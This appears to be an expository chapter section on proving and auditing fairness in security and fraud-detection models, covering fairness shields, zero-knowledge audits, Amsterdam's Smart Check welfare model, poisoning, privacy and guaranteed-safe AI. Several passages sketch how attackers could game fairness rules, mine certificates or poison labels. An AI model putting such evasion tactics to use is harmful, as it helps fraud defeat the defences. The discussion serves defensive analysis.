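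An energy shield intervenes earlier and at random. It reverses decisions that increase the imbalance, with a probability that rises as the share moves away from a chosen point. Suppose the platform favours one company with probability *p*, and the shield should bring that company's share down to μ. Cano and colleagues prove that the share settles at μ exactly when the probability of reversal at that share is

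(*p* − μ)/*p*.

If *p* is 65% and μ is 50%, the shield reverses 23% of the decisions in that company's favour, or 15% of all decisions.

They also limit how often the share strays in the short term. With *L* and *U* as the lower and upper limits, the chance that the share is outside them after *t* decisions is at most

exp(−*t*(*L* − μ)²/32) + exp(−*t*(*U* − μ)²/32).

With a target of 50% and limits of 40% and 60%, this bound falls below 5% only after about 12,000 decisions. The bound is conservative, and their software calculates the probabilities for earlier decisions directly.

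The main results assume that *p* is known and constant. If *p* is constant but unknown, the shield can estimate it from past decisions, and the share still settles at the target. If *p* changes unpredictably, the shield cannot guarantee that the share reaches the target, but a strong enough shield can keep the share within a range in the long run.

Cano and colleagues extended the method to demographic parity between two groups and compared it with two earlier shields on census, credit and reoffending data. All three shields had to keep the gap between the groups' rates of favourable decisions within 15 percentage points, and the energy shield also had a long-run target of 7.5 points. The table gives averages over 18 combinations of dataset, protected attribute and training method, with 500 people in each test.

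| Shield | Gap at the end | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Energy shield | 2.6 points | 25 |
| StaticFair | 3.6 points | 24 |
| Dynamic | 7.2 points | 6 |

The energy shield had the smallest average gap but reversed about four times as many decisions as Dynamic, whose average gap was also well under 15 points. None of the tests involved a security system.

In advertising, a company loses one slot when a decision is reversed. In a security system, reversing a flag lets a suspected fraudster through, and reversing a clearance accuses someone on little evidence. Suppose the bank that flags 1.6% of one group and 3.2% of the other has 100,000 accounts in each group, and half of all its flags are correct. A shield could equalize the shares by clearing half the flagged accounts in the second group at random, which would let through about 800 fraudulent accounts. It could instead flag 1,600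 more accounts in the first group at random, of which only about three would be fraudulent.

The results are so poor because the shield uses past decisions, not the evidence in the present case. An operator could let it reverse only decisions near the threshold, or have it send cases to a reviewer instead. But the proofs assume that the shield can reverse any decision that increases the imbalance, so they would not cover these safer designs without further work.

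The shield also cannot target equal false positive rates instead of demographic parity, because that would require knowing at the moment of decision whether the applicant is innocent, which is what the bank needs the detector to determine.

Attackers could also manipulate a shield that equalizes flag shares. A gang could submit many hopeless applications under identities from one group. The flags on these would raise that group's flag rate and make the shield more likely to reverse the next flag, which might be on the application the gang wants approved.

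### Why secrecy makes audits hard

So far, the bank has tested its own model. Operators usually keep security models secret, so a regulator or customer who wants to rely on the result must trust that the bank ran the test honestly and on the model it really uses.

Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024) describe the two usual kinds of audit in *OATH*. In a black-box audit, the auditor can only submit cases and read the answers. A dishonest operator can use a fair model for the auditor and a different one for its customers (model switching). If the operator supplies the test data, it can also choose cases on which an unfair model looks fair (data forging). In a white-box audit, the operator hands over the model and its training data. Companies resist this because it exposes trade secrets, and privacy law may forbid it.

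*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) adds that even a trusted auditor cannot be sure that the operator uses the audited model for every later decision.

Cryptography lets an auditor check a model without seeing it. The operator first publishes a commitment, a string of characters calculated from the model's weights that reveals nothing about them but would no longer match if the operator changed them. The operator then uses a zero-knowledge proof to convince the auditor that those weights pass a stated check, without revealing anything else. An operator whose model fails the check has only a negligible chance of producing a convincing proof.

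### A certificate for each customer

FairProof, built by Yadav and colleagues, proves a form of individual fairness. The operator commits to the weights of a neural network before using it. Each customer then receives a decision, a number ε, and a proof that the decision would stay the same if the customer's protected attributes changed in any way and the other features moved by a total distance of up to ε.

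This kind of network divides the space of possible records into many pieces, and its output within each piece is a linear function. To find ε, the program starts from the customer's piece and explores its neighbours, nearest first, until it reaches a place where the decision changes. It repeats the search for every value of the protected attributes and reports the smallest distance. Calculating exact distances inside a zero-knowledge proof would take a great deal of computation, so the program calculates a lower limit, and the true distance may be larger than the one reported.

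On German credit data, a certificate took an average of 1.17 minutes to produce and was 43.5 kilobytes in size, and customers could check it in seconds. However, the networks had two hidden layers with at most ten neurons in total, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not be practical for very large models.

The certificate also creates a security problem. It hides the weights but reveals ε, which is how far an applicant's record can change without altering the decision. A fraudster whom the bank has refused would learn that changes smaller than ε are useless. The fraudster could also compare certificates for several applications to look for the direction in which ε shrinks fastest. Cryptography does not prevent this because the certificate is meant to reveal ε.

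### Auditing the answers that customers received

OATH proves group fairness instead, and it covers the decisions that real customers received. It works in three phases:

1. **Certification.** The operator commits to a model and a set of test records. It sets a separate threshold for each group to reduce the gap between them, then proves in zero knowledge that the gap on those records is below a public limit.
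2. **Use.** A customer sends a signed application and receives a signed answer. The customer's device combines both into a short commitment and sends it to the auditor, who learns nothing about the application from it.
3. **Audit.** The operator proves that the gap is also below the limit for the applications it really received. The auditor checks a random selection of answers, still in zero knowledge, to confirm that they came from the committed model and that the operator did not alter the records.

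The third phase catches both kinds of cheating that Franzese and colleagues describe. An operator that certified its model on easy records must still prove that the model is fair on the real applications, and an operator that switched models may be caught when the auditor checks the answers.

The number of answers an auditor must check need not grow with the number of customers. By the rule of three, if 1% of answers came from another model, a random check of 300 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time, whether the bank had ten thousand customers or ten million. But if the bank normally flags only 1.6% of applicants, substituting 1% of answers could add many unfair refusals. For the same 5% chance of missing a substitution rate of 0.1%, the auditor would have to check about 3,000 answers.

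Franzese and colleagues compare the running times as follows.

| System | Parameters in the model | Delay for each customer | Other work per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | 130 | 236 seconds | 80 seconds |
| OATH | 130 | 0.23 seconds | 0.006 seconds |
| OATH | 42.5 million | 0.23 seconds | 9.7 seconds |

The systems prove different things, so their speeds are not directly comparable. Still, a quarter-second delay is acceptable for an online application, while a four-minute delay often would not be. Ten seconds of computation after each query could still be expensive for a bank with millions of applications.

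### Honest proofs about dishonest data

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct, but not that the records it uses are true. Franzese and colleagues assume that customers do not falsify their applications, and leave the checking to outside mechanisms such as legal penalties for lying to a lender. In fraud detection, the applicants who matter most routinely lie. An audit of false positive rates would also need a trustworthy record of who was innocent, and the bank usually produces that record itself.

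They also assume that the operator, the auditor and the customers do not collude, and that neither the operator nor the auditor can invent customers. If a bank could create fake customers, it could fill the record with applications that make the totals look fair.

These assumptions fit some security systems poorly. In a police face search, the customer is a police officer, and the people a false match could harm do not know that a search took place. If the force also runs the software, the customer works for the operator, and nobody independent holds a record of the search. The protocol would need another witness, such as a court or an oversight body that received a commitment to every search.

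Even if the records are genuine, the proof covers only the calculation the parties specified. It cannot show that the chosen definition of fairness is the right one, that the permitted gap is small enough, or that staff treat flagged people alike.

The auditor could supply the test records instead. Franzese and colleagues allow for this but point out that collecting them takes time and money, and that a dishonest auditor could choose records that make a fair model fail.

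*FairZK* (2025) measures fairness from the model's weights and summary information about the inputs, without test records, so the operator does not have to prove the model's answer on each record. It produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. Its calculations include the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch the difference between two inputs. Limits built from such worst cases are often loose, so a fair model could fail to qualify. The summary information also has to be true. For a bank, it would describe the bank's own applicants, so an auditor would need some way to check it against the applications.

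## What weakens a guarantee in use

A zero-knowledge audit can prove that a bank calculated its error rates correctly, but the rates are accurate only if the bank knows which customers committed fraud. Security staff mostly learn this about the people a system flags, because those are the people they investigate. A fraudster the system clears usually stays in the records as an honest customer.

### The fraud that nobody finds

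Take a bank that investigates every flagged account and no others. It has two groups of 100,000 accounts each.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts flagged | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Flags confirmed as fraud | 800 | 800 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Fraud that nobody detected | 200 | 3,200 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 0.81% | 0.83% |

The bank knows only the first three rows, which are the same for both groups. It catches four-fifths of the fraud in one group and one-fifth in the other, but its records don't show this difference. It therefore cannot tell whether it satisfies equalized odds, which requires equal true positive rates.

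Hidden fraud affects other measures less. Demographic parity needs only a count of flags, and precision needs only the outcomes of flagged cases. The false positive rate depends on the number of innocent customers, but when fraud is rare, a few thousand hidden fraudsters barely change that number.

To estimate the missing row, the bank can investigate a random sample of the accounts it did not flag. Among 1,000 such accounts, it would expect about 2 frauds in the first group and 33 in the second, enough to detect a gap this large. To detect a smaller gap, such as a true positive rate of 80% versus 73%, it would have to investigate roughly 19,000 unflagged accounts in each group, nearly all belonging to innocent customers.

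The labels on investigated cases can be wrong too. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* that reliable labels typically don't exist for malware and network attacks. Researchers often rely on outside services such as VirusTotal, which runs a file through many antivirus programs, but the verdicts are not always consistent. If all of those programs miss a piece of malware, the test data will label it harmless, and a new detector's correct detection will count as a false positive.

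### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

Amsterdam built the Smart Check model to pick out welfare applications likely to contain serious errors. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined it with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the technical analysis, and MIT Technology Review's article also appears as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

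The model used 15 features, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to individual features. A flag led to an investigation rather than a rejection. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit the applicant's home.

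The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, so the model learned only from people someone had already chosen to investigate. More than half of these cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of the welfare population. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

### What the city meant by fair

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It chose to equalize what Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. The false positive rate divides the same number by the innocent people only, so

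false positive share = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

The choice is practical because the city could calculate the share by checking only flagged applications. It is weak when base rates differ, as they did in the figures for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
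| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

These figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants in the data and 40% of the others had done nothing that needed investigation. If the city had set the false positive share at 13.7% for both groups, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for an innocent Dutch applicant. The false positive share differs from an innocent applicant's chance of being flagged because about half the applications in these data needed investigation; the two would be nearly equal if wrongdoing were rare.

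The last row shows the opposite pattern from the others, because flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often. Definitions of fairness conflict here, as they did for COMPAS, and the city had to pick one.

### How the correction worked, and how it failed

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality 30% more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one.

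To correct this, the city changed how much each training record counted. Among applications labelled worth investigating, it gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western one. It did the reverse for the remaining applications. A model trained with the new weights should be less likely to treat features common among non-Western applicants as signs of error.

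On the test data, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. However, the gap in how often flags were wrong grew substantially. The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than others, and that difference also grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had objected that reweighting by nationality could still leave migrant women worse off.

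In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| | Caseworkers | Original model | Corrected model, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| By sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Women, by 22% |
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Dutch |

The bias had reversed. The journalists also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, and the city told them it had not examined this. The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations and find more errors per investigation, but it led to more investigations, and its flags were about as reliable as the caseworkers'.

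One cause of the extra flags is that the threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. If about half the training cases were worth investigating, a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that a case was worth investigating. If 7% of ordinary applicants are worth investigating, the same evidence gives only about a 9% chance. The threshold would have had to rise to about 0.94 to keep the chance at 56%. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and could easily have been raised, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

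Chance may account for part of the reversal. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be a gap of about 1.4 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of two. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the gap would be about 2.1. A pilot of this size could barely have established that the model was biased by sex, let alone that it was fair.

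### Why Amsterdam stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council in late November 2023 that he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, though he and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

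The city's own published accounts are more favourable. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, claims that the model judged applications better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The text describes the pilot as not yet completed, so its claims rest on earlier tests, although the entry now marks the model as out of use. The project overview on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that the pilot "yielded positive results based on the chosen evaluation metrics" and that the council's concerns ended it.

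The journalists' version has better support because it uses group totals that the city calculated from the pilot, and it fits what de Koning and Groot Wassink said. The totals are still imperfect. The city could not exactly reproduce its earlier split between training and test data, and its new figures for the corrected model differ from those in its bias report, though not enough to change the conclusions.

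The sources also disagree about when the pilot ran. Lighthouse Reports gives June to August 2023, while the Algorithm Register gives April to July. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the end of the whole project in autumn 2024. More importantly, the Pulitzer Center article says caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot, while the technical analysis says the model had fully replaced them. If the technical analysis is right, the city had no human decisions to compare with the model's.

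The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients, had opposed Smart Check from the start. It persuaded the city to drop some features, including age, but argued in 2022 that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. This objection would have applied even to a model with equal error rates. Unequal treatment continued after the pilot ended, because the city went back to caseworkers who, according to its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often.

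### Which assumption fails

Amsterdam's test results did not carry over to live applications. Different changes break different assumptions, so a change that makes one guarantee worthless may leave another intact.

| Change after the test | Assumption that fails | Result that suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters adopt a new method | New fraud resembles the fraud in the test data | Bounds on true positive rates |
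| A costly change becomes cheap for attackers | The designer's list of attackers' costs is right | The practical value of a robustness proof |
| Different people apply | The sample or population model still describes them | Proofs and bounds on group fairness |
| The operator retrains the model | The model in use is the one tested | All earlier proofs and bounds |
| Past flags decide whom staff investigate | The labelled cases are a random sample | Bounds calculated from those cases |

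A proof of the flip test, which covers every possible record, survives every change in the table except retraining.

A new fraud method can make fraud appear to decline in a bank's records. If a quarter of fraudsters switch to a method that the bank's system never detects, the system's true positive rate falls from 80% to 60%, and it catches 600 frauds in a group instead of 800. If fraudsters use the method mainly against older customers, those customers lose most of the protection, while false positive rates do not change.

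A change in the mix of honest customers can also put the system outside the bank's specification, even if it treats every type of customer as before. Suppose the system wrongly flags 0.5% of established customers and 2% of newcomers, who have short records. When newcomers make up 10% of a group, the group's false positive rate is 0.65%. When their share rises to 40%, the rate is 1.1%. If the other group's rate stays at 0.65%, the ratio between the two rates is 0.59, below the specification's minimum of 0.8.

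Published tests often conceal these effects. In the review of 30 papers by Arp and colleagues, 73% at least partly used information that would not have been available in practice, such as malware samples from the future mixed into the training data. The detector has then already been trained on the new attacks used to test it. Almost half the papers reported only laboratory evaluations and did not discuss practical limits. Testing on data collected after the training period gives a more realistic figure, and monitoring can then detect changes in the flag rates, but neither reveals fraud that nobody investigates.

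### Investigations that create the next training data

Suppose an authority carries out 1,000 investigations a year in two groups of equal size, and 5% of people in each group have committed fraud. For historical reasons, it directs 600 investigations at the first group and 400 at the second, choosing people at random within each. It finds 30 frauds in the first group and 20 in the second.

A model trained on those counts attributes 60% of the fraud to the first group and assigns that group 60% of next year's investigations. The new results match its prediction. The imbalance can continue indefinitely even if the groups do not differ, and an authority that moved extra staff wherever it found the most fraud would increase the imbalance each year.

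Dividing by the number of investigations solves this problem, because 30 of 600 and 20 of 400 are both 5%. It stops working when staff investigate the most suspicious cases instead of people picked at random. The share of investigations that find fraud then depends on both how common fraud is and how well staff chose. A confidence interval does not correct for this, because its formula assumes a random sample. Adding more selected cases narrows the interval but leaves it centered on the wrong number.

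Feedback can also change the people themselves. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that equalizes approval rates between two groups by approving extra loans for the group with lower credit scores. If more of those borrowers default, their scores fall further. Applicants the bank refuses may apply elsewhere, and each new credit check can lower their scores. The same model that satisfied demographic parity on the first day may violate it some years later.

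FairSense, their tool, simulates such loops before anyone builds the system. The developer supplies a dataset that represents the population, a fairness requirement, and a rule for how decisions change people. If *q* is the current state of the population and *d* the system's decision, the next state *q*′ comes from a probability distribution,

*q*′ ~ *S*(*q*, *d*).

For loans, *S* might lower a refused applicant's credit score by a random amount around some average. The program simulates the loop over many time steps, repeats the simulation until its estimate of long-term unfairness is precise enough, and then does the same for other settings. Comparing the results shows which settings affect unfairness most, such as the approval threshold or how sharply scores fall after a default.

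She and colleagues applied the tool to lending, risk scores for opioid drugs and predictive policing. They argue that an imperfect model of the environment can still show developers where to concentrate, though they don't claim to forecast what will happen. That seems right for lending, where credit records give some idea of how scores respond. But a bank that simulated fraudsters would have to guess how they react to being caught, and a wrong guess could lead it to choose the wrong setting. Such simulations are useful for planning, but they don't provide a guarantee the way a proof or a confidence bound does.

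An operator can weaken the loop by choosing some of the people it investigates at random. In the authority's case, even 100 random investigations a year in each group would find about 5 frauds in each, and over several years the records would show that the groups are alike. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited every applicant at home, which was close to a complete check. It stopped partly to spare people who had done nothing wrong, and random investigations bring back some of that intrusion to keep the data representative.

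### How opponents exploit a fairness rule

An opponent who knows a fairness rule can look for cases where it makes the system lenient. Thieves can apply under identities from a group with a lenient threshold, or flood a shield with hopeless applications. Both attacks work even when the rule operates as designed, and neither requires access to the model.

Publishing how a system works makes it easier to evade. A 2025–2026 document of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, acknowledges that potential fraudsters could use information about a risk profile to adapt their behaviour. It accepts that public bodies may have to withhold the algorithm, or publish it without the indicators that people can manipulate, provided they can justify the exception. Citizens then lose the means to check whether a withheld indicator stands in for nationality or wealth.

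Other attacks, called poisoning, corrupt the data a model learns from. *Measuring Equality in Machine Learning Security Defenses* (Richards, Raff and Matuszek, 2023) lists several kinds from earlier research. Some widen the gap in error rates between a privileged and an unprivileged group. Others damage a model's performance for only one part of the population.

Damage to one group is hard to notice in overall figures. If a group makes up 2% of customers and its error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the overall error rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points. A security team that checks error rates by group, even if only to satisfy a regulator, is therefore more likely to discover the attack.

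An attacker can also distort the fairness measure more easily in a small group. Suppose a bank estimates its false positive rate by counting upheld complaints. In a group with 1,000 innocent customers and 10 false flags, upholding ten invented complaints would double the estimated rate from 1% to 2%, and a bank bound by an equality rule would have to relax its threshold for that group. In a group one hundred times as large with the same initial rate, the same ten complaints would raise the estimate only from 1% to 1.01%.

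Defenders can limit the damage by controlling where labels come from. A bank can have its own staff confirm a sample of complaints, cap how much any one source contributes to training, and keep a trusted set of cases that outsiders cannot add to. If group error rates on the trusted set jump after retraining, the bank can go back to the previous model while it investigates. It can also base the rule on group membership that it has verified independently of the application.

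Some defences against poisoning can themselves be unfair. Many discard unusual records, since corrupted ones tend to stand out. If a bank drops the most unusual 1% of 10,000 records, and half of those dropped belong to a minority that supplied only 500, the minority loses 10% of its records and everyone else loses about 0.5%. A model trained on the remaining data will probably be less accurate for the minority, on whom the bank already had the least data.

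### Voice commands and defences that reject some speakers

Defences against evasion can treat groups unequally even when nobody is attacking. Richards and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a factory robot controlled by spoken commands. To prevent accidents, its makers add a program that rejects any recording it classifies as a likely attack. They test only the program's overall accuracy, and it systematically rejects commands from men in their twenties with Indian accents. The program is a learned security system, and each genuine command it rejects is a false positive.

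The researchers tested such defences on two collections of short English recordings whose speakers had stated their own age, gender and accent. AudioMNIST has 60 people saying the digits, and the same people appeared in training and testing. Common Voice Clips has 13 words, with 15,115 recordings for training and 7,640 for testing. It was meant to represent a system used by people whose voices were not in its training data. Its training recordings were unbalanced, with a quarter coming from women and almost half from speakers with United States accents.

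They trained 40 models on each collection with different combinations of three defences. Adversarial training adds deliberately altered recordings to the training data so that the model learns to classify them correctly. Noise augmentation adds random noise to the training data instead. The third defence changed the network's design, chiefly by removing batch normalization, a step that keeps the values inside a network on a common scale. They excluded models that did no better than guessing, which left 25 for AudioMNIST and 34 for Common Voice.

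The researchers then tested each surviving model against increasingly strong attacks, giving the attacker full knowledge of how the model worked. For each group, they calculated the area under the curve of accuracy against attack strength. They measured unequal protection as the largest difference in this area between groups.

Adversarial training was associated with smaller gaps by accent and age when the model had been trained on the same speakers. With the more varied Common Voice speakers, it was associated with larger gaps by accent, gender and especially age. Removing batch normalization was associated with larger gaps on both datasets, even though it raised average accuracy without an attack from 60% to 94% on AudioMNIST. Noise augmentation generally improved accuracy under attack and was only weakly associated with the gaps.

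These are correlations across a few dozen models, and the two collections differ in size and vocabulary as well as in whether the speakers were known. Still, they show that it is unsafe to generalize about how robust training affects fairness. Earlier research mostly compared the classes a model recognizes, often in balanced datasets, and found some classes easier to attack than others. For real social groups, the direction of the effect seems to depend on who will use the system.

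A second experiment compared two ways of rejecting suspicious recordings. Neural rejection measures how closely a recording resembles the training data and rejects it if the difference is too great. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the recording and takes a vote, much as Giri and colleagues' malware detector does with programs, and rejects the recording if the top two answers are too close. More copies make a clear result more likely, because a 600 to 400 vote is far less likely to be due to chance than a 6 to 4 vote.

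The experiment included no attacks, so every rejection was a mistake. On Common Voice, neural rejection rejected about 34% of genuine commands, averaged over all thresholds. Randomized smoothing rejected between 0.1% and 12%, depending on the number of copies. The table gives the largest difference between groups in percentage points.

| | Neural rejection | Smoothing, widest gap | Smoothing, narrowest gap |
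|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.4 | 6.9 | 0.2 |
| Age | 10.1 | 11.9 | 0.4 |
| Accent | 27.3 | 17.8 | 0.3 |

With 1,000 copies, smoothing had smaller gaps than neural rejection on all three characteristics. Richards and colleagues therefore recommend rejection methods that use sampling. Their results also suggest that collecting more recordings from a neglected group could reduce its false rejections under smoothing, since groups with more training data generally had fewer of them. Under neural rejection, the amount of data for an accent made almost no difference.

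The recommendation needs a further test because the experiment did not measure how many attacks either method would have stopped. Smoothing with many copies rejected almost nobody, and a defence that never rejects anything has no gaps between groups. One method's threshold is a level of familiarity and the other's is a statistical test on votes, so averaging over the same range of numbers does not compare the methods at equal levels of security. A fair comparison would set both methods to stop the same share of attacks and then count false rejections by group.

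Giri and colleagues' detector, which uses only 50 copies, raises the same question. If apps from some regions or from small developers produce closer votes, their certificates will be weaker, and an operator that sends close cases for review will delay those apps more often.

Zhang and Sun in 2025 and Ma and colleagues in 2026 found that fairness alone can be built in with little loss of accuracy. Their data included nobody trying to evade detection, however, so how much accuracy is lost by combining fairness with resistance to attack remains unsettled.

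### What privacy costs small groups

Security data include bank transactions, messages and faces, so operators may also have to promise privacy. The usual exact definition is differential privacy, which a procedure satisfies if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Procedures usually achieve this by adding random noise.

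The same amount of noise does more harm to a small group than to a large one. If a bank publishes the number of false flags in each group with ε = 0.1, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14.

| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent customers | 99,000 | 990 |
| True number of false flags | 800 | 8 |
| True false positive rate | 0.81% | 0.81% |
| Typical error from the noise | 0.014 points | 1.4 points |

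The published figure for the large group is nearly exact. For the small group, the error is larger than the rate itself, so a regulator could not tell whether the system treats that group fairly. Setting ε to 1 would reduce both errors tenfold but weaken the privacy guarantee.

Researchers have long warned that private training can also widen the gap in accuracy between groups. The common method limits how much any single record can change the model and adds noise at each step. The model can still learn patterns shared by a large group because many records contribute to them. A small group with unusual records has less total influence, and the noise hides more of it. More data from the small group or a weaker privacy setting narrows the gap.

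Privacy law can obstruct fairness checks even when no noise is added. European data protection rules prevented Amsterdam from giving Lighthouse Reports the records of individual applicants, so the journalists sent their tests to the city, which ran them and returned totals for eight demographic groupings. Lighthouse Reports found no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, but acknowledges that the arrangement depended on trusting the city. Totals for single characteristics also cannot show how the model treated migrant women, the group that de Zwart had feared the correction would miss.

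## Fairness and the case for provably safe AI

Aircraft makers and nuclear operators have to show regulators, with numbers, that serious failures are very unlikely. Some AI researchers want developers of powerful or safety-critical AI systems to do the same. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out and argues for a research programme for this. Its 17 contributors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper describes possible methods but does not present a finished system.

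They argue that testing alone can't support strong guarantees, because an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. For example, evaluators examined ChatGPT for several months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. The paper mentions unfair decisions only briefly, as an AI risk, but a fairness proof has the same structure as the guarantees the paper proposes.

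### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee of this kind has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

One of the paper's examples is a security system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its world model would relate molecular structure to disease, and its specification would require the system to reject any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen. The verifier would check that the risk from each accepted sequence stays below a stated limit.

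Group fairness proofs have the same components.

| | Physical safety | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| World model | How a car, its passengers and other traffic move | A population model of the people the system will judge |
| Specification | The probability of a collision stays below a limit | One group's false positive rate is at least 0.8 times the other's |
| Verifier | A program that bounds the probability of a collision | A program such as FairSquare or VeriFair |

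Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and say that strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. FairSquare's upper and lower bounds appear to meet the standard for level 9. The National Physical Laboratory's test of police face search looks more like level 2, which is a standardized set of tests that outsiders can audit and compare.

At the highest level for world models, no model is needed because the specification holds in every possible world. The flip test, which requires that changing only a protected attribute never changes the output, comes close to this level because it covers every possible record. However, without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs depend on inputs, not what happens to people afterwards, such as whether a flag leads to a phone call or an arrest.

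### Planning for a population that changes

FairSquare's verdict depended on a single assumed population, and small changes to that population reversed the verdict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a set of possible human behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them.

The bank in the earlier example wrongly flags 0.5% of established customers and 2% of newcomers. If newcomers make up between 10% and 20% of each group, each group's false positive rate lies between 0.65% and 0.8%. The lower rate is then at least 0.81 times the higher, so the bank meets its limit of 0.8 for every population in the set. If the share of newcomers could reach 25%, the ratio could fall to 0.74 and the guarantee would no longer hold.

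The bank can also monitor the share of newcomers in each group. If it rises above 20% in either group, the guarantee no longer applies, even if nobody has yet measured an unfair result. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring, along with a backup system that can take over when the world model looks wrong. For the bank, the backup might be human review of every flag.

They also show how doubts about the world model reduce the strength of a guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a specification proved for *n* steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least

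(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With a 0.1% chance of error each day, the chance of a year without error is only 69%. It could be lower in security, because fraudsters look for behaviour that the model leaves out.

### Where fairness and physical safety are weakest

For physical safety, the weakest component is usually the world model. Nearly everyone agrees that a car shouldn't hit a pedestrian, but it's hard to predict what pedestrians, drivers and worn brakes will do. For fairness, the weakest component is the specification. A bank can describe its honest applicants reasonably well from its own records, and verifiers can already check small models, but people disagree about which statistic should be equal across groups.

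The contrast is less sharp in practice. A chatbot that must never give harmful advice has a specification problem too, because "harm" is vague, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. Fraud detection also has a world-model problem whenever the fairness definition depends on catching the guilty, because nobody has a reliable model of future fraudsters.

### From the 2018 report to the Singapore Consensus

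Doubts about specifications predate the current programme. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) reported on a workshop in Oxford the year before. Engineers had by then proved the correctness of some complex conventional software, including a compiler and the core of an operating system, but workshop participants expressed "substantial skepticism" about proving the same of AI because some modern systems were so complex. The report also pointed out that the desired properties of AI systems are often hard to specify in advance, and therefore hard to verify.

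The report described proofs about parts of a system, such as its hardware or security protocols, as more promising. One property it hoped to see proved was a limit on how far an attacker's inputs can deceive a system. Within about three years, Chen and colleagues proved such limits for small malware and spam classifiers. The report did not list fairness because unintended problems such as algorithmic bias were outside its scope.

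*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It concerns general-purpose AI, such as chatbots and software agents, and has no section on fairness, but its distinction between verification and validation is useful here. Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, while validation means checking whether the specification meets the needs of users and society. A verifier can do only verification, but most disputes about fairness, including the one over COMPAS, are about validation.

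The document calls for research on both. For validation, this research would develop methods for balancing the preferences of people who disagree and for checking that specifications comply with the law. The document calls disagreement "a fundamentally unsolvable problem" but notes that societies have accepted ways of managing it, such as voting. It also proposes that testers attack the specification as well as the finished system. A tester might notice, for instance, that a bank could lower its false positive rate by counting dormant accounts.

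It lists three lines of research on verification: turning what a model has learned into formally verified code, building world models with formal guarantees, and assembling systems from smaller verified parts. It adds that current methods can't provide strong assurances about how the most advanced models behave.

### The argument from specification

The difficulty of defining fairness suggests an argument that it lies outside the programme altogether:

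1. To guarantee that a system has a property, someone must specify that property.
2. No single specification captures fairness.
3. Therefore nobody can guarantee that a system is fair.

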